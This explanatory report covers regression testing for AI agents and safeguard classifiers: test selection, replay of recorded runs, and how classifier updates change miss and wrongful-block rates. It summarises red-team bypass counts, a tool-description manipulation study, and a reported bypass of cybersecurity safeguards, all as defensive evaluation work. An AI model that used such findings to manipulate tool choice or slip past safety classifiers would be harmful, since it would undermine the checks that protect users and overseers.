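*From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a tool into its name, description, input format and code. The model receives all of these except the code. A tool usually also has permissions, which limit what it can do and for whom.

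Suppose that traces of the support assistant show it calling the refund tool in 120 of the 500 scenarios. Which scenarios the shop should rerun depends on what it changes:

| Part of the tool | Example of a change | Effect on the model's input | Scenarios to rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Fix a rounding error | Different results after a call | The 120 that call the tool |
| Input format | Require a reason for each refund | A new format in every scenario | All 500 |
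| Description | Mention late deliveries | New text in every scenario | All 500 |
| Permissions | Raise the refund limit from £50 to £100 | Fewer refusals after a call | The 120, plus new ones for refunds of £50 to £100 |

The shop needs to rerun only the 120 scenarios after fixing the rounding error. Nothing changes in the other 380, because the model receives the same prompt and tool description and the corrected code never runs. The shop still needs to run the 120 from start to finish, because the model reads the tool's result before it writes its reply.

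The fix could still affect a delivery scenario if the refund code also updates a record that the scenario reads. The count of 120 may also be too low, because the model doesn't always call the same tools when a scenario is rerun. A scenario that calls the tool in one run out of ten has a 73% chance of not calling it in any of three recorded runs. It is safer to include every scenario that has called the tool in any stored run.

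A change to permissions can affect more scenarios than the table suggests. If the shop limits the refund tool to logged-in customers by removing it from the model's list of tools for everyone else, the model's input changes in every scenario where the customer isn't logged in.

### Why a new description can affect every scenario

A tool's description helps the model decide whether to call the tool, so a new description can cause calls in scenarios that had none. Suppose a customer asks about compensation for a parcel that is two days late. The assistant explained the policy under the old description, but it issues a refund under a new one that mentions late deliveries. If the shop retests only the 120 scenarios where the assistant used to call the tool, it could find missing or incorrect calls there. It would not see any wrongful refunds in the other 380 scenarios, even if they occurred in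 eight of them.

*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which models chose between two tools to answer requests. The tools were identical except that one description had an extra sentence claiming that the tool was the most effective and should be called whenever possible. GPT-4.1 used that tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the other in 10.5%. Even when the descriptions were the same, it used the first tool on the list in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Adding a tool or changing the order of the list can therefore also affect the model's choices.

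These figures probably overstate the risk for the shop, which has only one refund tool. GPT-4.1 used at least one of the two tools correctly in about 79% of cases with the extra sentence and 81% when the descriptions were the same, so the edit changed its choice of tool much more than its success rate. Every request in the experiment needed a tool, so the results don't show how often a new description causes an unnecessary call.

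*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) notes that tool descriptions, input formats and results usually share the model's limited input with the conversation. Making a refund tool's description much longer could therefore leave less room for a long conversation, even if the customer never asks about a refund.

Correcting a faulty tool description can cause a regression too. Wang and colleagues examined 10,831 MCP servers and found that 3,449 had descriptions that gave the wrong meaning for an input. A developer who uses one of these tools may have added a line to the system prompt to work around the error. Once the tool's owner corrects the description, that line could cause a new mistake.

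### Structural tests

Before a full retest, a team can run cheaper tests of the connections between components. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how BMW and Amazon Web Services do this. Their tests check the trace of a run for particular events, such as a call to the right tool with the right inputs. They can also replace the model with a mock that returns responses written in advance, which makes the test fast and repeatable and avoids charges for the mocked model calls.

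In one test of an assistant for drivers, a mock model greets the driver and requests a check of the vehicle. The real model takes over when the driver asks for winter tires next Monday. The test passes if the trace shows that the assistant looked up the available appointments and booked the right one. Because the test doesn't depend on the wording of the reply, it is easy to repeat in other languages.

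The teams test in three layers, starting with each component by itself, then the interactions between components, and finally the whole product. They move to the next layer only if every test in the current one passes. A pull request that breaks a tool can therefore fail within seconds, before anyone pays for a system-level test.

A mock gives the same response whatever the system prompt or tool description contains, so mocked tests can't show whether editing either one changes the model's behavior. Code coverage can mislead for the same reason. The tests for BMW's driver assistant ran 96% of its code, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the model's possible decisions they covered.

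Checking the trace can also be too strict. A test that requires two tool calls in a fixed order will fail when a new model makes them in another acceptable order. Kohl and colleagues report faster diagnosis and easier test writing, but they didn't measure how many faults the tests caught or how much money the tests saved.

### Replaying recorded runs

A developer's mock responses may not resemble what the model does in real use. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, use recorded responses instead. Their tool saves the input and output each time an agent calls the model, calls a tool or decides which step to take next. In what they call cut-point replay, the developer can then rerun the agent with some steps executing new code and the others returning their recorded outputs.

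In one of their examples, an agent receives a request for a trade worth about $1,000, but treats the amount as a number of shares and sells 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. The developer adds a limit to the trading tool and tests it as follows:

1. The first model call returns its recorded output, which is the mistaken request to sell 1,000 shares.
2. The new version of the trading tool runs on that request.
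3. The final model call also runs live, using the tool's new result.
4. The test passes if the tool blocked the sale.

The benchmark contains six such failures, including a refund based on an order number, an email to too many people and the deletion of an important file. In all six, the test failed with the original code and passed with both the corrected code and a harmless edit. When Chawla and Koul instead replayed every step from the recording, the test failed for all three versions, because the tool returned its old result and the new code never ran.

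They also made 192 small alterations to the corrected tools, such as changing a comparison or a number, to see whether the tests would detect them. Cut-point replay detected 51 and full replay detected none. None of the 141 missed alterations let the recorded unsafe action through. In 110 cases, the alteration made no difference to the tool's decision on the recorded input, so no test built from that recording could have detected it. The other 31 changed only details that the test did not check. To check a refund limit properly, the shop would need recordings of requests just above and below the limit, as well as the original failure.

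The benchmark shows that the mechanism works, but it is weak evidence of how many faults the tool would catch in a real product. Chawla and Koul wrote the failures, fixes and tests together, and each agent takes only three steps. The models are also simulated, so the benchmark doesn't show how well the tests work when a live model's responses vary.

### When a recording stops being valid

A recorded output is valid only if the step that produced it would still receive the same input. A new system prompt or tool description changes the model's input, so old model responses can't test these changes, just as they can't test a new model. The model has to run live from its first call.

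A code fix can also change what the product does partway through a run. Suppose the old refund tool reported success for an order that didn't exist, and the new version returns an error. In the recorded final reply, the model promised the customer a refund, so it has to write a new reply. If it now asks for the correct order number, a person or another model has to play the customer from that point.

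Chronicle detects some of these problems by reporting an error if a step occurs more or fewer times in the replay than in the recording. But Chawla and Koul point out that this check misses a change in the order of the steps if the counts stay the same. It would also miss a payment call whose amount changed in the replay.

A stricter check would compare each step's input with the recorded one and stop using the recording at the first meaningful difference. The developer would have to exclude details that always change, such as timestamps. Some steps also depend on information outside their recorded input. For instance, a tool that reads the current stock level may return a different result for the same request tomorrow.

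Even a valid recording covers only one of the paths the product could take. Given the same message and prompt, the model might request a refund of £45 in one run and £4,500 in another. A replay can show that the new code blocks the £4,500 request, but measuring how often the model makes that request requires repeated live runs.

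## Can a small subset of tests stand in for the full suite?

A new model or an edited system prompt could affect all 500 of the shop's scenarios, so skipping only the scenarios that don't depend on the changed component saves no test runs. The shop could still run just 50 scenarios and accept some risk of missing a problem. It should choose those 50 based on what it wants to know.

Suppose the old version passes 450 scenarios and fails 50, and the shop plans to rerun a subset of 50. To estimate the overall pass rate, it needs a subset that resembles the full suite, so about 45 should be scenarios the old version passed. The other five can't reveal regressions, because the old version already failed them. To find regressions, the shop should choose the passing scenarios most likely to break. But their pass rate would be a poor estimate for the full suite, since fragile scenarios fail more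 often than ordinary ones.

Even a perfect estimate of the pass rate wouldn't reveal negative flips that gains elsewhere cancel out.

### Estimating the overall pass rate

Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, developed a way to estimate a coding agent's score from a small share of its tasks. They use traces as well as past results, because two tasks with the same result can involve very different behavior. An agent might fail one task by repeating the same command and another by never running the tests. Their best method works as follows:

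1. Run the full suite at least once, and preferably three times, and keep the traces.
2. Group the tasks by how often they passed. Three runs give four groups, from tasks that never passed to tasks that always did.
3. Remove words from the traces that reveal the result, such as "passed" and "exit code 0", and names that identify the software project.
4. Turn each step of a trace into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents the meaning of the text. Then describe the whole trace by the average of its steps, how much they vary, and its first, middle and last steps.
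5. Find the average trace in each group and choose the tasks whose traces are closest to it. A group with 60% of the tasks gets 60% of the places.
6. After a change, run only the chosen tasks and use their pass rate as the estimate.

Without step 3, the embeddings might mostly record whether the agent succeeded, which the groups already record. The researchers found the telltale words by listing those that were much more common in passing traces than in failing ones, or the reverse, and reviewing the list by hand. The cleaning removed only the obvious clues, and a simple classifier could still predict the result from the remaining text with 66% to 80% accuracy, probably because some kinds of task are harder than others.

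The data were 31,779 traces from 58 runs, covering three kinds of change:

- **No change:** 45 runs of one agent, OpenHands, with the same model.
- **A new model or new settings:** six runs of OpenHands on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.
- **A new agent:** seven runs on the same 500 tasks, by five different agents.

The researchers always chose the subset from earlier runs and tested it on later ones. For new models and new agents, they also drew 1,000 artificial suites of 250 tasks from the 500, so a 10% subset contained only 25 tasks. The table gives the errors, in percentage points, for subsets of that size. The typical error is an average over later runs that gives extra weight to large misses, and the largest error is the biggest miss on any later run.

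| Method of choosing 10% of the tasks | Typical error, new model | Typical error, new agent | Largest error, new model | Largest error, new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.3 | 7.2 | 13.8 | 15.0 |
| At random within each group | 5.0 | 4.2 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Closest to the average trace in each group | 4.3 | 4.0 | 8.6 | 9.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from grouping the tasks by past results, which doesn't require traces or embeddings. The traces add protection against an unlucky draw. The largest errors in the first two rows are for a typical random draw, but in one draw in 20, the largest error from random choice within groups reached 15 or 16 points. In one extreme case with a 5% subset, random choice within groups picked 12 tasks that all passed when the agent used the model Kimi K2, so the estimate was 100% when the true pass rate was 43%. Choosing the tasks closest to the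 average trace gave an estimate of 42%.

Errors can be larger than nine points. The nine-point figure seems to summarize the largest errors across the 1,000 suites, because that 57-point miss is bigger than any error the paper's tables give for random choice within groups. The largest error on some suites was therefore probably well above nine points.

Grouping matters because the most typical tasks in an easy suite are easy ones. When Ayyad and colleagues left the groups out and used only the embeddings, the average error rose by 30% to 37%. The traces matter less with larger subsets. At 20% of the suite, choosing randomly within groups had a typical error of about three points, almost the same as the full method. For the shop, drawing 100 scenarios that way might be easier than building and maintaining a system to process traces.

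**Token use.** The six runs with different models used 3.44 billion tokens, and the paper reports that 10% subsets would cut this to 345 million. A single full run used between 335 and 945 million tokens, so a subset would save about 300 to 850 million per retest. Some tasks used up to 492 times as many tokens as others, so a subset with 10% of the tasks could have used far more or less than 10% of the tokens. The subsets the method chose used 10.5% on average, which would make the total closer to 360 million.

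### How small a regression the estimate can show

A subset with a typical error below five points can catch a severe regression, such as an update that breaks a quarter of the suite, but many regressions are smaller. Xu and Wu measured nine changes in average score between GPT versions, and eight were under 4.3 points. Claude Code's length limit caused a 3% drop.

The shop's errors might be somewhat smaller than these, because its 10% subset would contain 50 scenarios instead of 25. Running both versions on the same 50 would also cancel part of the error, since a subset that is too easy raises both scores. The size of this second benefit is unknown because Ayyad and colleagues measured the error in one version's score, not in the difference between two versions' scores.

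A small subset may miss the broken scenarios entirely. Suppose an update breaks ten of the suite's 500 scenarios, lowering the pass rate by two percentage points. A random subset of 50 would include one of the ten on average, but it has a 35% chance of including none. Even if one does fail, a single new failure is weak evidence, as the earlier sample-size formulas show.

Choosing typical scenarios could make this worse if the update breaks unusual ones. Ayyad and colleagues warn that their best method may miss unusual failures introduced by a new agent. For such changes, they suggest a variant that reserves 10% of the subset for the tasks with the most unusual traces. Its typical errors were 4.4 points for a new model and 4.0 for a new agent, so the estimate loses almost no accuracy. A subset of 50 would give the shop five unusual scenarios.

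They recommend running the full suite regularly, for example before each weekly release, and using the subset for changes in between. The full run also provides fresh traces for choosing the next subset. This seems sensible as long as nobody treats a stable subset score as proof that nothing broke, since it rules out only large overall losses. A large drop on 50 scenarios is a reason to stop and investigate.

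### Finding the slices that got worse

CASPER, the method that Muse and colleagues developed, looks for damage in particular slices. It divides the suite into slices by how the agent behaved, instead of by subject. The researchers tested it on mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding agent, with the same 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. From each trace they calculated ten signals:

- Two describe how the agent moved between stages of work, such as exploring the code, editing it and testing it. One measures how far it jumped between stages, and the other compares its mix of stages with that of successful runs.
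- Two concern testing: the share of turns the agent spent on it, and how many of those turns ended in an error.
- Three concern files. They measure whether the agent edited the same files as a known correct fix, whether it concentrated on one file, and whether it explored, edited and tested the same files.
- Three measure how closely the agent followed the plan in its instructions.

An evolutionary search then forms the slices. It starts with many random ways of dividing the suite, then combines and alters the better ones over thousands of rounds. A division is good if the tasks within each slice had the same result and similar signals, and if the slices differ from one another. The search produced 52 or 60 slices of five to 19 tasks each, depending on the agent's version and model. On average, at least 97% of the tasks in a slice had the same result, compared with 74% to 84% for two standard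 clustering methods.

Because of this uniformity, a few tasks can represent a whole slice, but the slice may have no obvious subject. If slice 31 gets worse, a developer has to read the traces to find out what its tasks have in common. With a subject such as "late deliveries", the developer would already know where to look.

After a change, CASPER ranks the slices in four steps:

1. It trains a model on the old version's traces to predict success from the ten signals.
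2. It runs between one and four tasks from each slice on the new version.
3. A classifier labels each slice as regressed, improved or unchanged. It considers how much the failure rate changed among those tasks and what share of the slice they make up.
4. Regressed slices go to the top of the list. Within each label, the slices whose predicted chance of success moved most come first.

The team can then test the slices at the top of the list more thoroughly. Muse and colleagues tried this on two model changes and two prompt edits. They measured how quickly a developer would find the regressed slices by working down the list, compared with going through the slices in random order.

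| Change | Tasks solved, before and after | Slices that got worse | Gain over random order, one run per slice | Gain, four runs per slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% to 63.4% | 13 of 52 | 8% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 | 71.4% to 76.8% | 7 of 52 | 14% | 46% |
| Prompt edit: new instructions for submitting work | 56.4% to 50.6% | 28 of 52 | 34% | 43% |
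| Prompt edit: new format for commands | 37.8% to 62.4% | 12 of 60 | 27% | 44% |

The first prompt edit mainly renamed the command for submitting finished work and clarified when to use it, and the agent solved 29 fewer tasks. The second raised the score by nearly 25 points, but results worsened on a fifth of the slices.

The gains in the last two columns are probably too optimistic. Muse and colleagues tried 12 versions of the method and reported the best one for each change, which they could identify only after seeing the results. For the Claude upgrade with three runs per slice, the worst version did worse than a random order. Muse and colleagues also removed slices from the comparison until half of those left had regressed. In the real Claude upgrade, only seven of 52 slices regressed, so a developer would have to check many more slices that had not regressed.

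A random order is also easy to beat. A slice can't regress if the old version failed every task in it, so a team could put the slices that used to pass first, without running anything. Muse and colleagues didn't compare CASPER with this rule, which might account for much of CASPER's advantage over a random order. For the first prompt edit, the old version solved 56% of the tasks and 54% of the slices got worse, so nearly every slice that could regress may have done so.

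The definition of a regressed slice is also loose, because a single extra failure counted as a regression. Each version attempted each task only once, so some of these regressions were probably random variation, which occurs even at the temperature of zero the researchers used.

CASPER still needs four runs from each of 52 slices, a total of 208 runs or 42% of the suite, before any slice is examined more closely. The classifier must also be trained on earlier changes that have full results from before and after. On changes outside its training data, it identified 66% to 88% of the regressed cases. For a support assistant, the classifier would also need different signals, such as whether the assistant looked up the order before issuing a refund.

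The two-stage approach seems more useful than this particular ranking. The shop could run four scenarios from each of its 20 slices (80 runs), then run the rest of any slice with a new failure. If an update reliably breaks 15 of the 25 late-delivery scenarios, the four have a 98% chance of including at least one of them. If it breaks only two, the chance is 30%.

### Predicting individual negative flips

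Predicting which scenarios will flip and running only those would take even less compute. Sheng and Lu tested whether this is possible on six updates between open models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used two benchmarks each for multiple-choice questions, math and code. Some of the signals they used to predict flips measure one model's uncertainty, such as its confidence in its answer. Others compare the two versions, for example by measuring the difference in the probability they assign to the same answer.

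Each signal's score is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen negative flip a higher risk than a randomly chosen case that stayed right, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. For the five updates within a model family, the new model's confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85 on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, but only 0.57 to 0.68 on a set of hard math problems. On code, comparing the two versions often added useful information, though how much depended on the update. The code results are less certain because one of the two code benchmarks had only 10 to 17 flips per update. No signal was best for every task and update, and combining several rarely beat the best single one.

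One explanation Sheng and Lu suggest is that a multiple-choice answer is a single decision, so the model's confidence in it captures most of the risk. But one wrong line can make a program fail, even if the model was confident about nearly all the others. The same may be true of a support assistant that makes several tool calls, but Sheng and Lu tested only single responses.

Even a company with the required access to the model's internals would find these signals hard to use for choosing tests. The new model's confidence is available only after that model has run, so it can reduce the number of answers to grade but not the number of runs. The old model's confidence is available in advance, and it predicted flips fairly well on MMLU-Pro, with scores between 0.74 and 0.84. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, its scores were only between 0.44 and 0.64. Retesting only the scenarios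 where the old model was unsure would therefore miss many regressions in code.

Sheng and Lu tested falling back on the old model only in a simulation, which sent the riskiest 10% of benchmark questions back to it. In three examples, the better signal caught between 29% and 40% of the negative flips, but they picked that signal after seeing the results. Only one of the three had a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, because the old model also got wrong some questions that the new one had got right.

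### Learned test selection in large software companies

Large software companies already skip many of their tests after each change, using models trained on past results to predict which tests the change is likely to break. Some have published how much they miss. *Predictive Test Selection* (2018) describes a system at Facebook that runs less than a third of the tests that depend on the changed code, yet catches over 95% of test failures and over 99.9% of faulty changes. *Data-driven test selection at scale*, by Bhagwan, Guptha and colleagues at Microsoft, reports a simpler statistical model that works across hundreds of code repositories and catches more than 99% of pull requests with bugs.

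Facebook's two figures differ because a faulty change often makes several tests fail, and selecting any one of them is enough to catch it. If the system had an independent 95% chance of selecting each failing test, it would miss a change that broke three tests about once in 8,000 times, but a change that broke only one test once in 20. A low miss rate for faulty changes therefore gives little assurance if the worst faults show up in only one test.

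*Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (Plyusnin, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system at T-Technologies, whose largest repositories receive up to 100 code changes a day. The system's model selects tests based on which files a change touched, how often those files have changed, how often each test has failed recently, and which changed files are closest to the test in the project's folders. It selects 15% of the tests and detects over 95% of the failures, and the tests finish 5.9 times faster. An older system at the company, based on records of which code each test runs, typically selected 40% to 50% of the tests on one major project.

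These results apply fairly directly to the ordinary code in an AI product, but less well to the prompt and the model:

- **The change itself contains less information.** A list of changed files is a good clue when a project has thousands of files. After an edit to the system prompt, the list always contains the same file.
- **Results vary between runs.** Plyusnin and colleagues removed unstable tests from their data. The shop can't do that, because almost any of its scenarios could sometimes fail.
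- **Old results become outdated.** The company's dataset had about 65,000 test results, of which 0.8% were failures. With 50 full retests a year, the shop would need more than two and a half years to collect as many. By then it would probably have replaced its model, and Cacioli found that the regressions from one upgrade are little guide to the next.

Facebook still runs all the tests every few hours, and T-Technologies runs the tests it has accumulated in a nightly batch, so a fault that the selection misses usually lasts hours rather than months. Regular full runs would also let the shop measure its miss rate, by checking how many of the regressions they reveal the subset would have caught.

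### Scenarios that no selection method may drop

Suppose that in one of the shop's scenarios, a customer asks the assistant to refund somebody else's order to the customer's own card. The assistant has refused in every full run so far. All the methods above could leave this scenario out:

- The method based on typical traces puts it in the large group of scenarios that always pass. Few others resemble it, so its trace is probably far from the group's average.
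- CASPER runs at most four scenarios from its slice, and this one may not be among them.
- A model trained on past failures has no failure to learn from.

The first of these methods also picks the same subset every time until the next full run, so the shop could make ten prompt edits in between without running this scenario once. If the shop drew a new random 10% after each edit, it would have a 65% chance of including the scenario at least once.

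Like the negative flip rate, these methods don't account for how bad a failure would be. The shop therefore needs a list of mandatory scenarios to run after every change that could affect them, even when the selection method omits them.

The list should cover actions that are harmful and hard to undo, such as paying out money or revealing a customer's address, as well as any serious failure that has happened before. The shop should choose scenarios by how severe a failure would be, not by how likely it is. It also has to keep the list short, because a team that adds a scenario after every complaint will end up running most of the suite again.

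One run of each mandatory scenario is not enough, because if an update makes the assistant issue the stolen refund 5% of the time, a single run has a 5% chance of catching it, while ten runs have a 40% chance. Running 20 mandatory scenarios ten times each takes 200 runs, which cost $24 at the middle price used earlier, 12 cents per run with grading. Running a representative subset of 50 more scenarios once each brings the total to $30 per version, half the cost of running all 500 scenarios once.

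The shop should report the two sets of results separately. The mandatory scenarios are not typical of what customers ask, so mixing them into the subset would distort the estimated pass rate. Averaging the results could also hide the failure the mandatory list is meant to catch. If the assistant issued the stolen refund in one of the 200 mandatory runs and everything else passed, the combined score would still be 99.6%.

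## What needs retesting when a safeguard classifier changes?

A safeguard classifier may be the only thing that stops a harmful reply after the model writes it, so changing the classifier can affect scenarios that no test selection method should drop. Part of the retesting takes little compute, because a team can run the classifier on stored text without running the rest of the product. Other parts need live runs, and some need people to try to get past the safeguards.

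### Where classifiers sit

Many products, like the shop's assistant, screen the request with an input classifier and the reply with an output classifier, and some use several classifiers. In ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI checks the written request and any uploaded pictures before generating an image, then checks the finished image. A probe is a kind of classifier that takes less compute to run. It applies a simple formula to the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

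Products also differ in what they do after a classifier blocks a request. The shop's assistant might show a fixed apology. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes many blocked requests to a less capable model, so a new classifier can change which model answers.

### Two kinds of error

A classifier can pass harmful content or block harmless content:

miss rate = harmful items passed ÷ all harmful items

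wrongful block rate = harmless items blocked ÷ all harmless items

Most classifiers give each item a score and block it if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds wrongful blocks, so a vendor can improve either error rate by moving the threshold. For a fair comparison, the shop can set the thresholds so that both versions wrongly block the same share of harmless items, then compare their misses.

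Papers often combine the two errors into an F1 score, which is 100% if there are no errors:

F1 = 2 × harmful blocked ÷ (2 × harmful blocked + harmful passed + harmless blocked)

An F1 score can hide a serious fault. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that the security company Sangfor updated six times. On one new style of attack, the original version had an F1 score of 84%, which looks respectable. It caught 97% of the harmful requests but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones written in the same style. On gambling requests, it missed 57% of the harmful ones.

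Some classifiers can also refer cases for human review. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested a set of pattern-matching rules and four LLM judges on actions proposed by AI agents, 560 of which should have been blocked. One judge referred 47 of these for review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they counted as misses. The 9.8% figure is more accurate for a product where nobody reviews the referred cases.

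### The cost to ordinary users

Suppose a product receives one million harmless requests a day and wrongly blocks 0.1% of them. If a new classifier raises the rate to 0.3%, wrongful blocks rise from 1,000 to 3,000 a day.

Harmful requests are rare in most products, so most blocks may be mistakes. If the same product receives 100 harmful requests a day and blocks 95 of them, 91% of its blocks are mistakes at the lower false-positive rate and 97% at the higher one.

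The shop's 500 scenarios are too few to detect such a change. Even if all of them were harmless, the expected number of wrongful blocks would rise only from 0.5 to 1.5. The earlier sample-size formula gives about 8,500 harmless conversations per version. Running these as system-level tests at 12 cents each would cost about $1,020 per version. Running only the classifier on stored conversations might cost a tenth of a cent each, or $8.50 for all 8,500.

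Users can report wrongful blocks only if they can tell that something was blocked. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologized for hiding one of Fable 5's safeguards from users and decided to make it visible. Anthropic had estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

### What stored conversations can show

To rescore stored conversations, a team runs the old and new classifiers on the same text and compares the results. Reviewers then mainly need to read the conversations where the results differ. Suppose the team rescores 20,000 conversations, and the new version blocks 70 that the old one passed. If reviewers find that 60 were harmless, the team must weigh 60 new wrongful blocks against 10 new correct ones.

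Reviewers who read only the cases where the two classifier versions disagree won't find harmful content that both missed. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a partial remedy for unlabeled production conversations. A stronger model judges each conversation without seeing the classifier's decision, and a separate review checks the cases where the model and classifier disagree and a sample of those where they agree.

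The result also depends on which conversations the team has stored. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b had a higher F1 score than GPT-5 Thinking on one public dataset (82.9% against 79.8%) and a lower score on another (79.3% against 81.0%).

Rescoring works only up to the point where the new classifier would have changed the conversation, much as a recorded agent run stops being valid when a step's input changes. The shop needs live runs in several situations:

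- **The new version passes a request that the old one blocked.** The model never received the request, so there is no stored reply to check.
- **The new version blocks a message partway through.** The customer might rephrase it, give up or ask for a person, and the stored conversation contains none of this.
- **The output classifier blocks a reply after a tool has run.** The assistant may already have issued a refund when the classifier blocks the confirmation. The customer asks again, and only a live run will show whether the assistant pays twice.
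- **Another model answers blocked requests.** The team has to test that model's replies too.

A shadow deployment falls between the two methods. The new classifier runs on live traffic and records its verdicts, but doesn't block anything. This gives an up-to-date estimate of how often it would block, though it still can't show what users would do after being blocked.

### When the model and the classifier fail together

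A harmful reply reaches the user only if the model complies with the request and the classifier misses it. Suppose the shop sends 1,000 harmful test requests. The model complies with 100 of them (10%), and the classifier misses 50 of the 1,000 (5%). If the two failures were independent, the classifier would miss five of the 100 cases where the model complied, and 0.5% of the requests would get through.

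The classifier and the model may fail on the same requests, because a request that is hard to recognize as harmful can mislead both. Suppose that out of 1,000 harmful requests, the classifier misses 50 and the model complies with 100. If 20 requests are in both groups, 2% get through, four times the 0.5% expected if the failures were independent.

| Product | Model complies with | Classifier misses, among those cases | Gets through |
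|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Failures that coincide | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| New model, same classifier | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Old model, new classifier | 10% | 30% | 3% |

In the third row, the shop has changed only the model, yet three times as much harmful content gets through. This assumes that the classifier reads replies and misses the same share of harmful replies from the new model as from the old one. A classifier that reads only requests would miss the same 50 requests whichever model the shop used, so at most 5% could get through.

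The new classifier in the last row might miss only 40 of the 1,000 requests, compared with the old one's 50. If the model complies with 30 of those 40, the product is still worse than before. Replacing either the model or the classifier therefore requires measuring the joint failure rate again.

If only the classifier has changed, the team can retest without running the model again, provided it has stored replies from an earlier test. To get these, it runs the model on the harmful requests once with the classifier turned off. It can then run each new classifier on the stored replies. If the model changes, the team has to generate new replies.

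Yang's measurements show that coinciding failures are a real problem. Two LLM judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Together they would have missed 1.1% if their failures were independent, but they missed 5.2%. Using judges from different companies didn't clearly help. The pattern-matching rules missed 13.4% alone and 1.3% when combined with one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected from independence. Yang also added rules that cut the rules' own misses by about a fifth, but these caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed.

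These figures don't cover attackers who adapt to the safeguards. The rules were also much weaker on unfamiliar material, missing 53% of the actions in a set from outside the project.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found that wrongful blocks are also hard to predict from testing each safeguard separately. The experiment put seven safeguards around an older open model. The separate measurements, when combined, predicted that the product would refuse 60% of harmless test requests, but the assembled product refused 83%. Nobody would accept rates that high in a real product, but the 23-point error is a good reason to test the whole assembly.

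Anthropic trained its first Constitutional Classifiers on examples generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. It reported that in automated tests, 86% of attacks succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers. Roughly 5% of the attacks that worked on the model therefore also got past the classifiers. This ratio could be different for another model, even with the same classifiers.

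### An old classifier on a new model

A probe's errors can change substantially when a developer replaces the model it reads. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes on open models and set each threshold to block 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with a related version and kept the same probe and threshold.

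The wrongful block rate at least doubled in ten of 18 tests, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Eight of those ten were among nine tests that mostly replaced a raw model with its instruction-trained version, a bigger change than most products make. In the other nine tests, which were mostly updates to instruction-trained models, the rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one.

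The fall was the more dangerous result because the probe then caught only 37% of harmful prompts, down from 74%. Wrongful blocks also dropped by about 94%, which users would probably have welcomed.

Measuring how reliably harmful prompts score above harmless ones is a common check, but it would have missed all of this because the result barely changed in any of the 18 tests. If a new model adds one point to every score, the ranking stays the same, but many more harmless prompts reach the threshold.

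Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold so that the probe again blocked 1% of them. This returned the wrongful block rate to its target in all nine tests in the first group. Resetting the threshold this way requires no new labels, but measuring misses still requires prompts that the team knows are harmful.

A classifier that reads only text doesn't have this problem. But an output classifier still receives replies in a new style, so the shop should rescore it on the new model's replies.

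### Published results on classifier updates

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed before-and-after comparison. The researchers hired people to attack four versions of a system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a serious bypass if it got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

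| System | Model protected | Serious bypasses | Production requests refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads each reply together with the request | Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A small classifier that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
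| A probe that passes suspicious cases to a classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The last system's refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic during December 2025. That system refused requests slightly more often than the two before it, but at a small fraction of their cost. The refusal rates include correct refusals, so they don't measure how often each system wrongly blocked a request. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, a difference that an overall refusal rate can hide.

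Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The 0.38% is an increase in refusals, equal to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, and Anthropic said it wasn't statistically significant. The fall from 0.073% to 0.050% is a fairer comparison, equal to 230 fewer refusals per million requests.

The evidence of better protection is encouraging but limited. If the last system had been no better than the first, 198,000 attempts would have produced an average of 3.7 serious bypasses, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The testers' rewards and questions also changed between rounds, and the systems protected different models. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the difference in models matters little because the classifiers provide most of the protection.

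Two later updates to Fable 5's classifiers each came with a figure for only one kind of error. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a retrained classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. It also says that the classifier flags harmless coding requests more often, but gives no figure for the increase. A US government center tested the safeguards before and after the change and judged both versions extremely strong.

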